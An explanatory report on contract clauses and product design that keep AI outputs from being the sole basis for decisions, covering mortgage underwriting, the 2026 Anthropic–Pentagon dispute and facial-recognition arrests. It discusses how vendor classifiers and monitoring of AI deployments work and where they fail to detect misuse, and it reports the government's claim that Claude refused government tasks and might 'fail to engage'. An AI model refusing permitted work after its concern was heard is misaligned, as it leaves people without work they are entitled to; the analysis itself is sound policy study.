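# AI outputs as support and never the sole basis for a decision: contract terms, product design and how well they hold

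## What it means to use an AI output as support only

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems often tell customers that an output may inform a decision about a person but must not be its only basis. An output is anything the system returns, such as a score, match, ranking, prediction, draft or recommendation. The idea appears in lending, insurance, policing and medicine. Vendors and lawmakers write it into sole-basis clauses, which are terms in a contract, policy or law that forbid basing a decision on an AI output alone. Product designers also try to build it into the software by making it harder to follow an output without thinking.

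### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a mortgage and uploads her tax returns and a year of bank statements. The lender runs them through income-analysis software, which returns a monthly income of $4,100 and a recommendation to decline. The figure is wrong because the software treated some customer payments as transfers between her own accounts. She earns $5,600 a month, which is enough for the loan.

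The electrician is invented, but products of this kind exist. Prudent AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) describes a platform for mortgage lenders that processes paystubs, tax returns and bank statements and returns analysis and recommendations.

Five parties are involved. A model developer trained the general-purpose model, and a product vendor built the income tool on top of it. Both count as vendors in the broad sense, since each supplies a model or a product built on one. The lender is the deploying organisation, the customer that uses the system in its own work. The lender's underwriter is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and is responsible for deciding. The electrician is the affected person.

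Each party in this chain has a contract only with the parties next to it. The developer has one with the product vendor, and the vendor has one with the lender. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states in its business terms that letting a customer build on its interfaces creates no direct contractual relationship between xAI and that customer's end users. The electrician is a step further removed than an end user because she never uses the product. She deals with the lender and may never learn the names of the developer or the vendor.

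The parties in this chain also know different things about how a decision was made. The developer can see the text that goes into and comes out of its model, and the lender can see the final decision, but often only the underwriter knows whether anyone opened the bank statements.

### Four things that can happen at the underwriter's desk

The lender may send the refusal letter automatically on the tool's recommendation, with no human involved. The underwriter may select all forty files in her queue and click "confirm", which puts her name on the refusal although nobody has looked at the file. She may open the file, read the tool's summary, skim a statement or two and accept the recommendation, as she does with nearly every file. Or she may work through the statements, notice that the supposed transfers carry invoice numbers, calculate the income herself and compare it with the tool's figure.

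A lender could describe each of the last three as using the output for support only, but the electrician can count on getting her loan only if the underwriter weighs the output against the other evidence.

What that underwriter does is usually called meaningful review, which is review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. Any one of these can be missing. An underwriter who has never handled self-employed income lacks the competence. One whose screen shows the summary but hides the statements lacks the information. One who needs two managers' signatures to approve an application against the tool's recommendation has less authority in practice than on paper.

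Deference means following an output without independently judging the case, for whatever reason. An underwriter who never opened the statements deferred, whether because she had no time, because her employer told her to follow the tool, or for some other reason. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and psychologists have tested for it in experiments. An underwriter who read the invoice numbers and still trusted the $4,100 may have shown this bias.

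A sole-basis clause also forbids something different from a duty of human review, although people often treat the two as the same. The credit bureau Experian (2026) states in its UK terms that its services are "not intended to be used as the sole basis for any business decision", and that clients are responsible for using them as one of a number of factors. Yet Experian advertises "real-time, automated decisions" in its product sheet for *PowerCurve Customer Acquisition* (2022), and in Australia it offers lenders fully automated credit decisions, with screens for staff to handle the applications that the system refers to them.

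A decision can draw on several factors without involving a human. A lender's program, for example, can combine a bureau score with stated income, a fraud check and the lender's own cut-off without anyone seeing the application. Conversely, an underwriter can make the decision by looking only at the score, in which case a human is involved but the decision still rests on the score alone. The words "based solely" in data-protection law raise a similar difficulty.

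### The contract terms and who can enforce them

A purpose restriction limits what the customer may do with an output. Advantage Credit (2026), a US supplier of credit scores, lets clients store scores only to further the purpose for which they obtained them, and forbids using them for prescreening or for developing and calibrating models. OpenAI goes further in its consumer terms, forbidding the use of any output about a person for credit, housing, medical or other important decisions about them. An underwriter who pasted the electrician's statements into a personal ChatGPT account and based her decision on the answer would break that term, even if she checked the answer carefully.

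A duty of human review requires a person in the process but does not limit what the AI output is used for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. They set no minimum for what the reviewer must read or how long the review should take. Read literally, the rule prohibits sending a credit refusal letter with no human involved. Whether it also prohibits an underwriter from confirming forty files unread depends on how "review" is interpreted.

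The wording of such duties can move from one document to another. In its business terms, OpenAI (2023) told customers to evaluate output for accuracy "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Its services agreement of May 2025 still makes the customer solely responsible for that evaluation but omits the phrase about human review. A customer now has to find the human review duty in the usage policies, which the agreement incorporates by reference.

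An acknowledgement is a statement by the customer, or a notice to it, that outputs may be wrong. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells data about businesses, describes its analytics as statements of opinion and as predictions whose performance it cannot guarantee in each case. This wording does not require a lender that uses the analytics to do anything differently. Its use comes in a later dispute, when the vendor cites it in response to a customer's complaint about a bad output.

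A contract can extend its rules to a customer's own users by requiring the customer to pass them on. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, required customers to make reasonable efforts to keep their users within Anthropic's acceptable use policy. Anthropic's terms for schools impose a related duty to notify users that factual statements in outputs may be false and need independent checking. The practice is routine in credit. Autocorp, a software company, uses its *Equifax Subscriber Terms* (2025) to bind subscribers of its credit product to a set of terms for Equifax data. But the rules bind the next party only if someone puts them in that party's contract. If the vendor of the income tool leaves human review out of its contract with the lender, the model developer can act against the vendor but has no contract claim against the lender.

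An audit right lets one party check whether the other complies. Under Experian's terms, each side may audit the other's use of data and software on reasonable notice, during working hours and normally once in a contract year, with more latitude where it reasonably suspects a material breach. Anthropic's school terms only require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. The audit right is probably the most important term for a duty of human review, because a vendor that never audits the lender cannot know whether the underwriter opened the file.

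A vendor can directly penalise a client by suspending or terminating its access. Prudent AI may immediately cut off a client that breaches its terms, with or without notice. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates its agreement or policies, but it must make reasonable efforts to give notice first. Where the UK's Consumer Duty applies, a set of rules on how financial firms treat retail customers, Experian gives the client 15 days to correct the misuse. If the client doesn't, Experian suspends it and allows another 28 days for a remedy before termination.

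An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from an outsider's lawsuit. OpenAI's customers indemnify it against third-party claims related to use of the services in violation of the agreement. OpenAI indemnifies customers in return, but its indemnities concern intellectual property, not errors such as getting an electrician's income wrong. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the indemnity for users of its programming interface to claims that an output infringes someone's rights.

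The company that can enforce a restriction on use is nearly always the one further up the supply chain, and it earns its fees from the customer it would have to punish. A vendor still has reasons to act, including its reputation and its own exposure to lawsuits and regulators, but none of these obliges it to act for a particular applicant.

### Why the electrician can rarely enforce any of this

Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. English and American law make exceptions for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit, and vendors word their contracts to avoid those exceptions. Experian excludes third-party rights under the UK statute that would otherwise allow them, with one exception in its terms on permitted users. OpenAI states that its agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries.

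Under Experian's terms, both parties promise to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers where the Consumer Duty applies. This promise obviously benefits the borrower, but the contract gives the borrower no right to enforce it.

Contract drafters can choose to give rights to outsiders. Agility Credit, which passes on terms for FICO scores, requires a client that uses an outside provider to name Fair Isaac, the company behind the score, as an intended beneficiary of its agreement with that provider, "with fully enforceable rights". Under the same terms, the client may not show a consumer her own score unless Fair Isaac approves in writing, the law requires it, or the lender has decided against her and gives the reason codes along with the score. A consumer who cannot see her score will find it hard to argue that a lender relied on it too heavily.

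The rights the electrician does have come mostly from statute. According to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance for US businesses, a lender that uses a credit report in an adverse decision must send the applicant a notice. It must include her right to a free copy of the report, her right to dispute errors in it, and a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. These rights apply to the report, which in the electrician's case may be accurate, because the mistake arose in the income tool. In the UK, Experian's terms are written on the assumption that a person can win compensation under data-protection law, and they let whichever company paid recover the other's share.

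### How one clause can protect her and also shift the liability

Prudent AI states in capital letters that it does not make credit decisions. It makes the lender solely responsible for reviewing and validating all outputs and requires the lender to indemnify it for claims arising from "any lending decisions made based on AI Outputs without appropriate human review and oversight".

If the electrician sued Prudent AI over a refusal that nobody reviewed, the lender would have to pay for the defence and any damages. The clause therefore helps her before anything goes wrong, because it gives the lender a reason to employ enough underwriters and let them read the files. After something goes wrong, the clause determines which company pays for an error that began in Prudent AI's software. Prudent AI also disclaims any warranty that its outputs are accurate and, with exceptions such as gross negligence,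 caps its liability to the lender at twelve months of fees.

There is a reasonable argument that the lender should bear the cost, because it sets caseloads and targets and only it can make sure that someone reviews the output. But the vendor knows far more about how often its tool misreads a bank statement, and a lender that cannot inspect the model may not know what its underwriters should check most carefully. The clause also does not define "appropriate". If an underwriter skimmed the file and agreed with the tool, as she always does, the lender would argue that her review was appropriate, and Prudent AI would have every reason to disagree.

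In a single paragraph, Experian says that clients should use its services as one factor among several and "therefore" limits its liability for errors in third-party data, which makes the advice part of its argument for limiting liability.

### What product design can add

The software's design affects the underwriter's work on every file, while a contract influences her only through her employer's instructions. Designers can choose from several measures, each of which can fail in a fairly obvious way.

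The income tool might return several candidates instead of one answer, such as $4,100, $5,600 and $5,200, each with the assumption behind it. The underwriter then has to choose, and she can see the assumption about transfers. If the tool ranks the candidates, though, she may take the top one.

If an AI tool withholds its verdict, staff no longer see the word "decline", but they still see the income figure and the flagged documents. This makes little difference where everyone in the office knows the cut-off, because they can infer the verdict from an income of $4,100 and a minimum of $5,000.

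Software can also require reviewers to enter their own view first. The underwriter enters her figure for income before the tool shows its own, and she must explain any difference. This takes more time than any other measure because she has to read every file in full. Under pressure, she can also type in any number to get past the screen.

The effect of requiring written reasons depends on which reviewers have to give them. Many systems could plausibly ask for a reason only when the reviewer departs from the output. Disagreeing then takes slightly more work than agreeing, and an underwriter with a long queue will notice the difference. Also asking for reasons when the reviewer accepts the output removes this imbalance, but reviewers may paste in stock sentences.

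If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes filling in six fields, the software encourages agreement whatever the contract requires. Removing one-click acceptance also reduces this imbalance, by making agreement take more effort. A designer can remove bulk confirmation, or keep the accept button locked until the underwriter has opened the bank statements, although she can still open them without reading them.

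Logging records who opened which document, for how long, and whether the final decision differed from the output, without changing what the user sees on the screen. Prudent AI makes lenders responsible for keeping audit trails of AI-assisted decisions and forbids them from interfering with its own logging. Without such records, a party with a right to audit has little to examine.

Vendor-side classifiers are the control furthest removed from the person making the decision. A classifier is a program that sorts prompts or outputs by type, and vendors use it to detect or block forbidden uses. OpenAI moved toward this kind of control in November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and announced a combination of automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog of its usage policies. A classifier could flag a stream of prompts asking a model to approve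 or refuse mortgage applicants, but it can't detect whether a person reviews the answers, because any review happens after they leave the vendor's servers.

### Counting overrides and minutes

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest number for managers to get from the logs, but it is also easy to misread.

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the underwriters override 30, a rate of 3%. At best, every override corrects an error and 70 errors remain. If the underwriters instead picked the 30 at random, they would on average override 3 wrong recommendations and 27 right ones. If the only options were to approve or decline, they would correct 3 errors and create 27, leaving 124 errors, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything.

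If *E* outputs are wrong, and reviewers correct *c* of them but change *w* correct outputs to wrong ones, then *E* − *c* + *w* errors remain. The override rate measures only the sum of *c* and *w*.

A low override rate does not prove that an underwriter is deferring to the tool, because the tool may be right. Suppose a lender's tool makes 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000. An underwriter who studies every file and corrects all ten will have an override rate of 1%, while a colleague who opens no files and accepts every recommendation will have a rate of 0%. A manager looking at a dashboard would see little difference between them. To tell them apart, the lender needs to have someone decide a sample of files again without seeing the tool's answers. It can then identify the wrong recommendations and count how many of them each underwriter changed.

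Review time is simpler to check, and a lender can calculate it before signing anything. Four reviewers with 120 hours each have 480 hours in total, or 7.2 minutes for each of 4,000 cases. If the lender doubles the cases without hiring anyone, they have 3.6 minutes per case.

Suppose that properly reviewing a self-employed applicant's statements takes six minutes. In a month with 4,000 cases, the underwriters can do this with a little over a minute to spare on each. In a month with 8,000 cases, under the same contract between lender and vendor, they can give six minutes to at most 4,800, which leaves no time for the other 3,200.

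## The dispute over AI limits in US military contracts

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sued the US Department of Defense for excluding it from military work. The company had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software identifies a target, decides that it meets the conditions for attack and launches the strike itself. The ban on autonomous warfare resembles a lender's duty of human review, since both keep a person in a decision that software could otherwise make alone. Unlike a lender, though, the department can declare a vendor a risk to national security if it dislikes the vendor's terms.

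### Anthropic's contract and the demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

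Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always contained the two limits. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a program that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. A software vendor that requires human review of loan refusals but never sees the loan files is in much the same position.

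In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

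Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael, however, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He had earlier described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

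Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

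The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 9 March Anthropic filed one case in California and another in Washington, because each statute has a different procedure for court challenges.

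### What OpenAI's contract says about human decisions

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the exclusion. It published the main terms a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. Its stated red lines include using its technology to direct autonomous weapons and to make high-stakes automated decisions. Yet the contract first allows use "for all lawful purposes", nearly the wording that Anthropic had turned down, and then adds the limits as qualifications.

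The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons". This ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes that policy itself. Even where the ban applies, the department could argue that the model is not directing anything independently if an officer presses "confirm" for each target, however little the officer read. It could also argue that a model which ranks possible targets for a person is not directing a weapon at all.

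A second clause says the system may not "assume" any other high-stakes decision for which those same laws, regulations or policies demand a person's approval. This wording bars the system from taking over a decision but still allows it to inform one. The clause requires approval only where an existing authority already does, and it sets no standard for what the person must read before approving, so an officer's signature might be enough.

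The main authority for weapons is the department's Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each use of force. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the directive does not define "appropriate".

Suppose the department wants a drone to search a valley for six hours and attack rocket launchers. If its rules require an officer to approve every strike, OpenAI's contract requires that too. If the rules only require a commander to choose the valley, the hours and the type of target, the contract may let the model pick the individual launchers. The published terms contain no separate rule against this. Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the department's rules required.

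In March 2026, Jake Laperruque, a surveillance policy specialist, asked in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* why the department would accept restrictions from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. The best available answer is probably that, although the two companies' restrictions had similar headings, OpenAI's weapons clause mostly holds the department to rules it already had.

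### Whether today's rules stay fixed

One concern is that the department could loosen the contract by loosening its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so any use must still meet the current standards even if the rules later change.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's reading that later policy changes would not alter the contract's requirements. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but in a sentence about verifying and testing autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to what policy "requires" without giving a date, so a government lawyer could read it as whatever policy requires on the day of the operation. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, and another clause may settle the question in its favour.

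Even on OpenAI's reading, the contract preserves a standard of "appropriate" judgement, with the vagueness that the word had in February 2026.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued in reply to critics that people can't both distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. She is right that a customer determined to misread one contract could misread another. The Decoder answers that an explicit exclusion leaves less to interpret than a reference to existing law, which also seems right. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare still needs a definition of "autonomous", but the customer can't change the ban by issuing a new directive.

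### What OpenAI could detect

OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls. The department can use the models only through the cloud, where they run alongside OpenAI's safety software. OpenAI does not put them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device.

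That holds for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, but not for every drone. The Decoder describes one that stays connected and takes its targeting decisions from a model on a server. Nothing runs at the edge in that case, yet there may still be no person between the model's answer and the weapon. Cloud deployment lets OpenAI monitor the traffic and, in principle, cut it off, but OpenAI cannot see what the drone does with an answer.

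OpenAI also runs classifiers on this traffic and updates them. It says this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". A classifier could plausibly notice a prompt that asks for a target and a firing decision. It might also notice requests arriving several times a second in an identical format, which would suggest a program is sending them. A request to rank ten vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers is much harder to classify, because the answer could go into an analyst's report or straight to a weapon.

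Suppose the model suggests 40 targets during a shift and an officer approves all 40. She may have studied the imagery for each one, or spent five seconds on each and looked only at the model's label. In both cases OpenAI's servers would hold 40 requests and 40 answers. The classifier could distinguish the two cases only if the officer's clicks and reading times also passed through OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI has not said that they do. Her 100% approval rate would not be evidence either way, for the same reason that an underwriter's low override rate is not.

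The people OpenAI sends are better placed to notice the problem. Under the agreement, engineers with security clearances help the department on site, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". An engineer who watched a shift could see whether the imagery appears beside the suggestion, how long officers have, and whether anyone ever rejects a suggestion. But OpenAI does not say how many of these people there are, or whether they may watch live operations or can stop one. The phrase "in the loop" can also mislead, because it describes OpenAI employees involved in the deployment, not the officers deciding whether to strike.

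OpenAI says that if it did find a violation, it could terminate the contract, as it could any other. Termination is a blunt response to an officer who approves strikes too quickly, and it would come after the strikes. Still, OpenAI can fairly claim that its arrangement is easier to police than Anthropic's was, because Anthropic had a stricter rule but could not see the prompts.

### OpenAI's principles on formal review

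OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* says that human judgement over critical decisions must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It recognises that reviewers may defer to outputs, lack the capacity to assess them, or be unable to understand the system and intervene. Where those risks are significant, OpenAI says it should help governments design tools that make it practical to review an output, escalate a doubt or switch the system off. It also promises to consider whether the system allows real judgement "during the act of decision-making", and not only whether a person is "nominally in the loop".

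This goes well beyond the company's general usage policies. It also addresses Laperruque's concern about systems with a "human in loop in name only". His example was Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. He writes that personnel spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and said they added only "a stamp of approval".

For the use of force, though, the principles specify that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints on use. OpenAI does not rule out targeting, but it promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of it.

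Judging in advance makes sense for a ship's crew under missile attack, who may not have time to approve each shot. The judgement that counts is their decision to switch on the defensive system in certain waters and against certain objects. The case for it is much weaker in a town. A commander who authorises attacks on military vehicles for six hours has not judged whether a truck that arrives in the fourth hour is carrying soldiers or vegetables. The model makes that judgement, and nobody reviews it. It's hard to see how this would count as judgement "during the act of decision-making", unless the commander's conditions were so narrow that they left the model very little to decide.

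The principles are also more permissive than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the principles, OpenAI declines to support systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". As in the Pentagon's directive, the word "appropriate" leaves open how much human involvement is required. The principles bind the department only where a contract repeats them, and OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited".

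### The case for each side

The government's argument begins with accountability, since voters choose the President and Congress but not a software company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* summarises the only outside brief that supported the government in Washington. The brief argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

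Commanders have a more practical reason to agree. Suppose a missile-defence crew has twenty seconds to respond, and the software refuses a request because it resembles one its developer trained it to refuse. The crew would have no time to call the developer. Testing beforehand would help, but such a refusal could easily first occur in a situation no tester had thought of. A commander may prefer a somewhat less capable model that always answers.

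Anthropic argues that large language models can make mistaken judgements and that the danger grows when they act with little or no supervision. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from a wish to second-guess the military's expertise. He has also said that he does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle. Because this argument rests on reliability, Anthropic could relax the limit as its models improve. The software in the twenty-second example could also make the opposite error, by not refusing when the object on the screen is an airliner.

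The two arguments mostly concern different questions. Democratic accountability is a strong reason for the department to decide what it buys, and Anthropic never disputed that. But accountability is not evidence that Claude can tell a missile from an airliner. The department would need test results to establish that, including how often tired crews make the same mistake. Anthropic may know more than anyone about how Claude fails, but that doesn't give it the right to decide how many errors a country at war should accept. Both sides might have been able to sign a contract that set an agreed test and error rate, but their argument over "all lawful uses" was about who would have the final say.

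### The California ruling of 27 August

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also set aside the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

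The department originally claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it had largely abandoned that claim by the time of the ruling. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a deployed model, that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the department and its cloud providers test every replacement before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

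Lin struck down the broader punishment of Anthropic, including the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. The government had conceded that Hegseth lacked the authority for that order, according to a summary of the ruling on Mondaq. Lin did not order the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendor.

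### The appeals ruling of 25 September

The Washington case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. In September it ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

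Section 4713 covers "any person", while section 3252 requires an adversary. Section 4713 also applies to someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse tasks, and that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the resulting test is what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

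The majority also thought the department's fear of refusal was realistic. Katsas wrote that the department had reason to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could train its contract limits into the model and was prepared to do so. He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure what Claude would do.

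The evidence for this looks weaker in the California record. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority was judging what Anthropic might build into a future Claude. The government's concern is easier to defend on that narrower point, because a company that considers a use unsafe has an obvious reason to train its next model to refuse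 it.

Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. She argued that Congress wrote it to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not that kind of threat. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

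On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department.

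### What a vendor can still insist on

Under both rulings, a vendor may refuse to sell without a restriction on use, and the department may buy from someone else. The courts disagree about what else the government can do to a vendor that refuses. In California, Lin held that the government can't punish Anthropic for its public criticism or cut it off from unrelated business. In Washington, the majority allowed the department to keep Anthropic's models out of defence work, including work by other contractors. Lin also found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

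The appeals ruling gives vendors a reason not to build their limits into their products, because the majority treated Anthropic's ability to do so as part of the risk. Building them in is the usual remedy for limits that exist only on paper, which do little for the people they are supposed to protect. OpenAI's classifiers could raise the same concern, since OpenAI can update them and a blocked request would interrupt the user's work. The department accepted that arrangement, and the court did not rule on it. But the phrase "any person" is broad enough to include OpenAI if the company and the department ever disagree about what OpenAI's software should refuse.

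Neither court had to decide whether the department had broken Anthropic's weapons limit, or what Anthropic could have done about it. So if a vendor suspects that an officer is approving every target without review, no ruling establishes how the vendor could prove a breach or whether a judge would enforce the limit during a war.

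## Facial recognition matches treated as grounds for arrest

Outsiders can rarely check what a military officer does with a target that software suggests, but arrests leave better records. In several American cities, lawsuits and criminal hearings have produced body-camera video, sworn testimony and warrant papers that show what detectives did after facial recognition software returned a match. The usual rule is that a match is only an investigative lead, so police may investigate the person but need independent evidence before making an arrest.

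### How a search produces a suspect

A detective starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its features. It has already done this for every photo in a database, so it can compare the lists, give each stored photo a similarity score and return the closest ones as candidates. The detective then chooses among them.

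The software can do all this correctly and still return only innocent people, because the culprit may not be in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, and the database contains the culprit in 60 of them. If the software always returns its best candidate, and ranks the culprit first 99% of the time when he is there, the top candidate is the culprit in about 59 searches and somebody else in the other 41. A vendor can set a minimum score below which the software returns nobody, but a strict minimum also misses culprits whose pictures are poor.

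A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him. The regional system in St. Louis searches more than 250,000 mug shots, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). If one stranger's photo in 100,000 passes the minimum score, a search returns two or three strangers' photos on average. Clearview AI, which collects images from the public internet, claims to have more than 50 billion. At the same rate, its software would return 500,000 strangers' photos, so it needs a much higher minimum score, and any stranger who still passes will look very much like the culprit.

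Police can also misread the match score as the probability that two images show the same person. It measures how alike the images are, according to a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. In Florida, police wrote in a report that software had identified Robert Dillon with 93 percent confidence as the man who tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. Dillon lived about 300 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the charge after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

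Published accuracy figures also don't show how reliable matches are in typical police use. Clearview claims "greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in a sales affidavit attached to the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026). A footnote ties the figure to federal tests on mug shots and on visa, border and webcam photos, not on dim stills from shop cameras. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer picking from a list of possible matches.

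### Where the rule is written

In its terms of service, dated 6 March 2026 and included in the same City of North Port contract packet, Clearview calls its results "indicative" and warns customers not to consider them definitive. It says the product is "neither designed, nor intended, to be used as a sole-source system" for establishing identity. Under the terms, search results are "provided solely as an investigative lead and must be independently verified by the Customer" before anyone relies on them for a legal purpose. In an older Q&A for police, Clearview wrote that officers "MUST conduct further research".

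None of these clauses specifies how much research is enough. Clearview is much stricter about credit, insurance, employment and housing, where customers may not use its results "in whole or in part, as a factor" in deciding who is eligible. A police department therefore can't give a search result any weight in hiring, but it can use one to open an investigation that leads to someone being jailed. The likely reason is the federal law on consumer reports, which could impose duties on Clearview if customers used its results for hiring or lending.

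Clearview can enforce the rule if it suspects misuse or receives a report of it. The customer must then cooperate with an audit of its account, and Clearview may suspend or end access. It may also take "any (or no) action". From the search histories it collects, Clearview can see that a detective ran a search but not whether he then checked an alibi. The contract caps Clearview's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which for North Port would be $11,400 in the first year.

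Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a rival product, Rekognition, under a stricter rule. AWS (2026) has "a moratorium on use of Amazon Rekognition's face comparison feature by police departments" in criminal investigations, except to find or identify missing people. The moratorium prohibits the use itself rather than limiting how much weight an output may carry.

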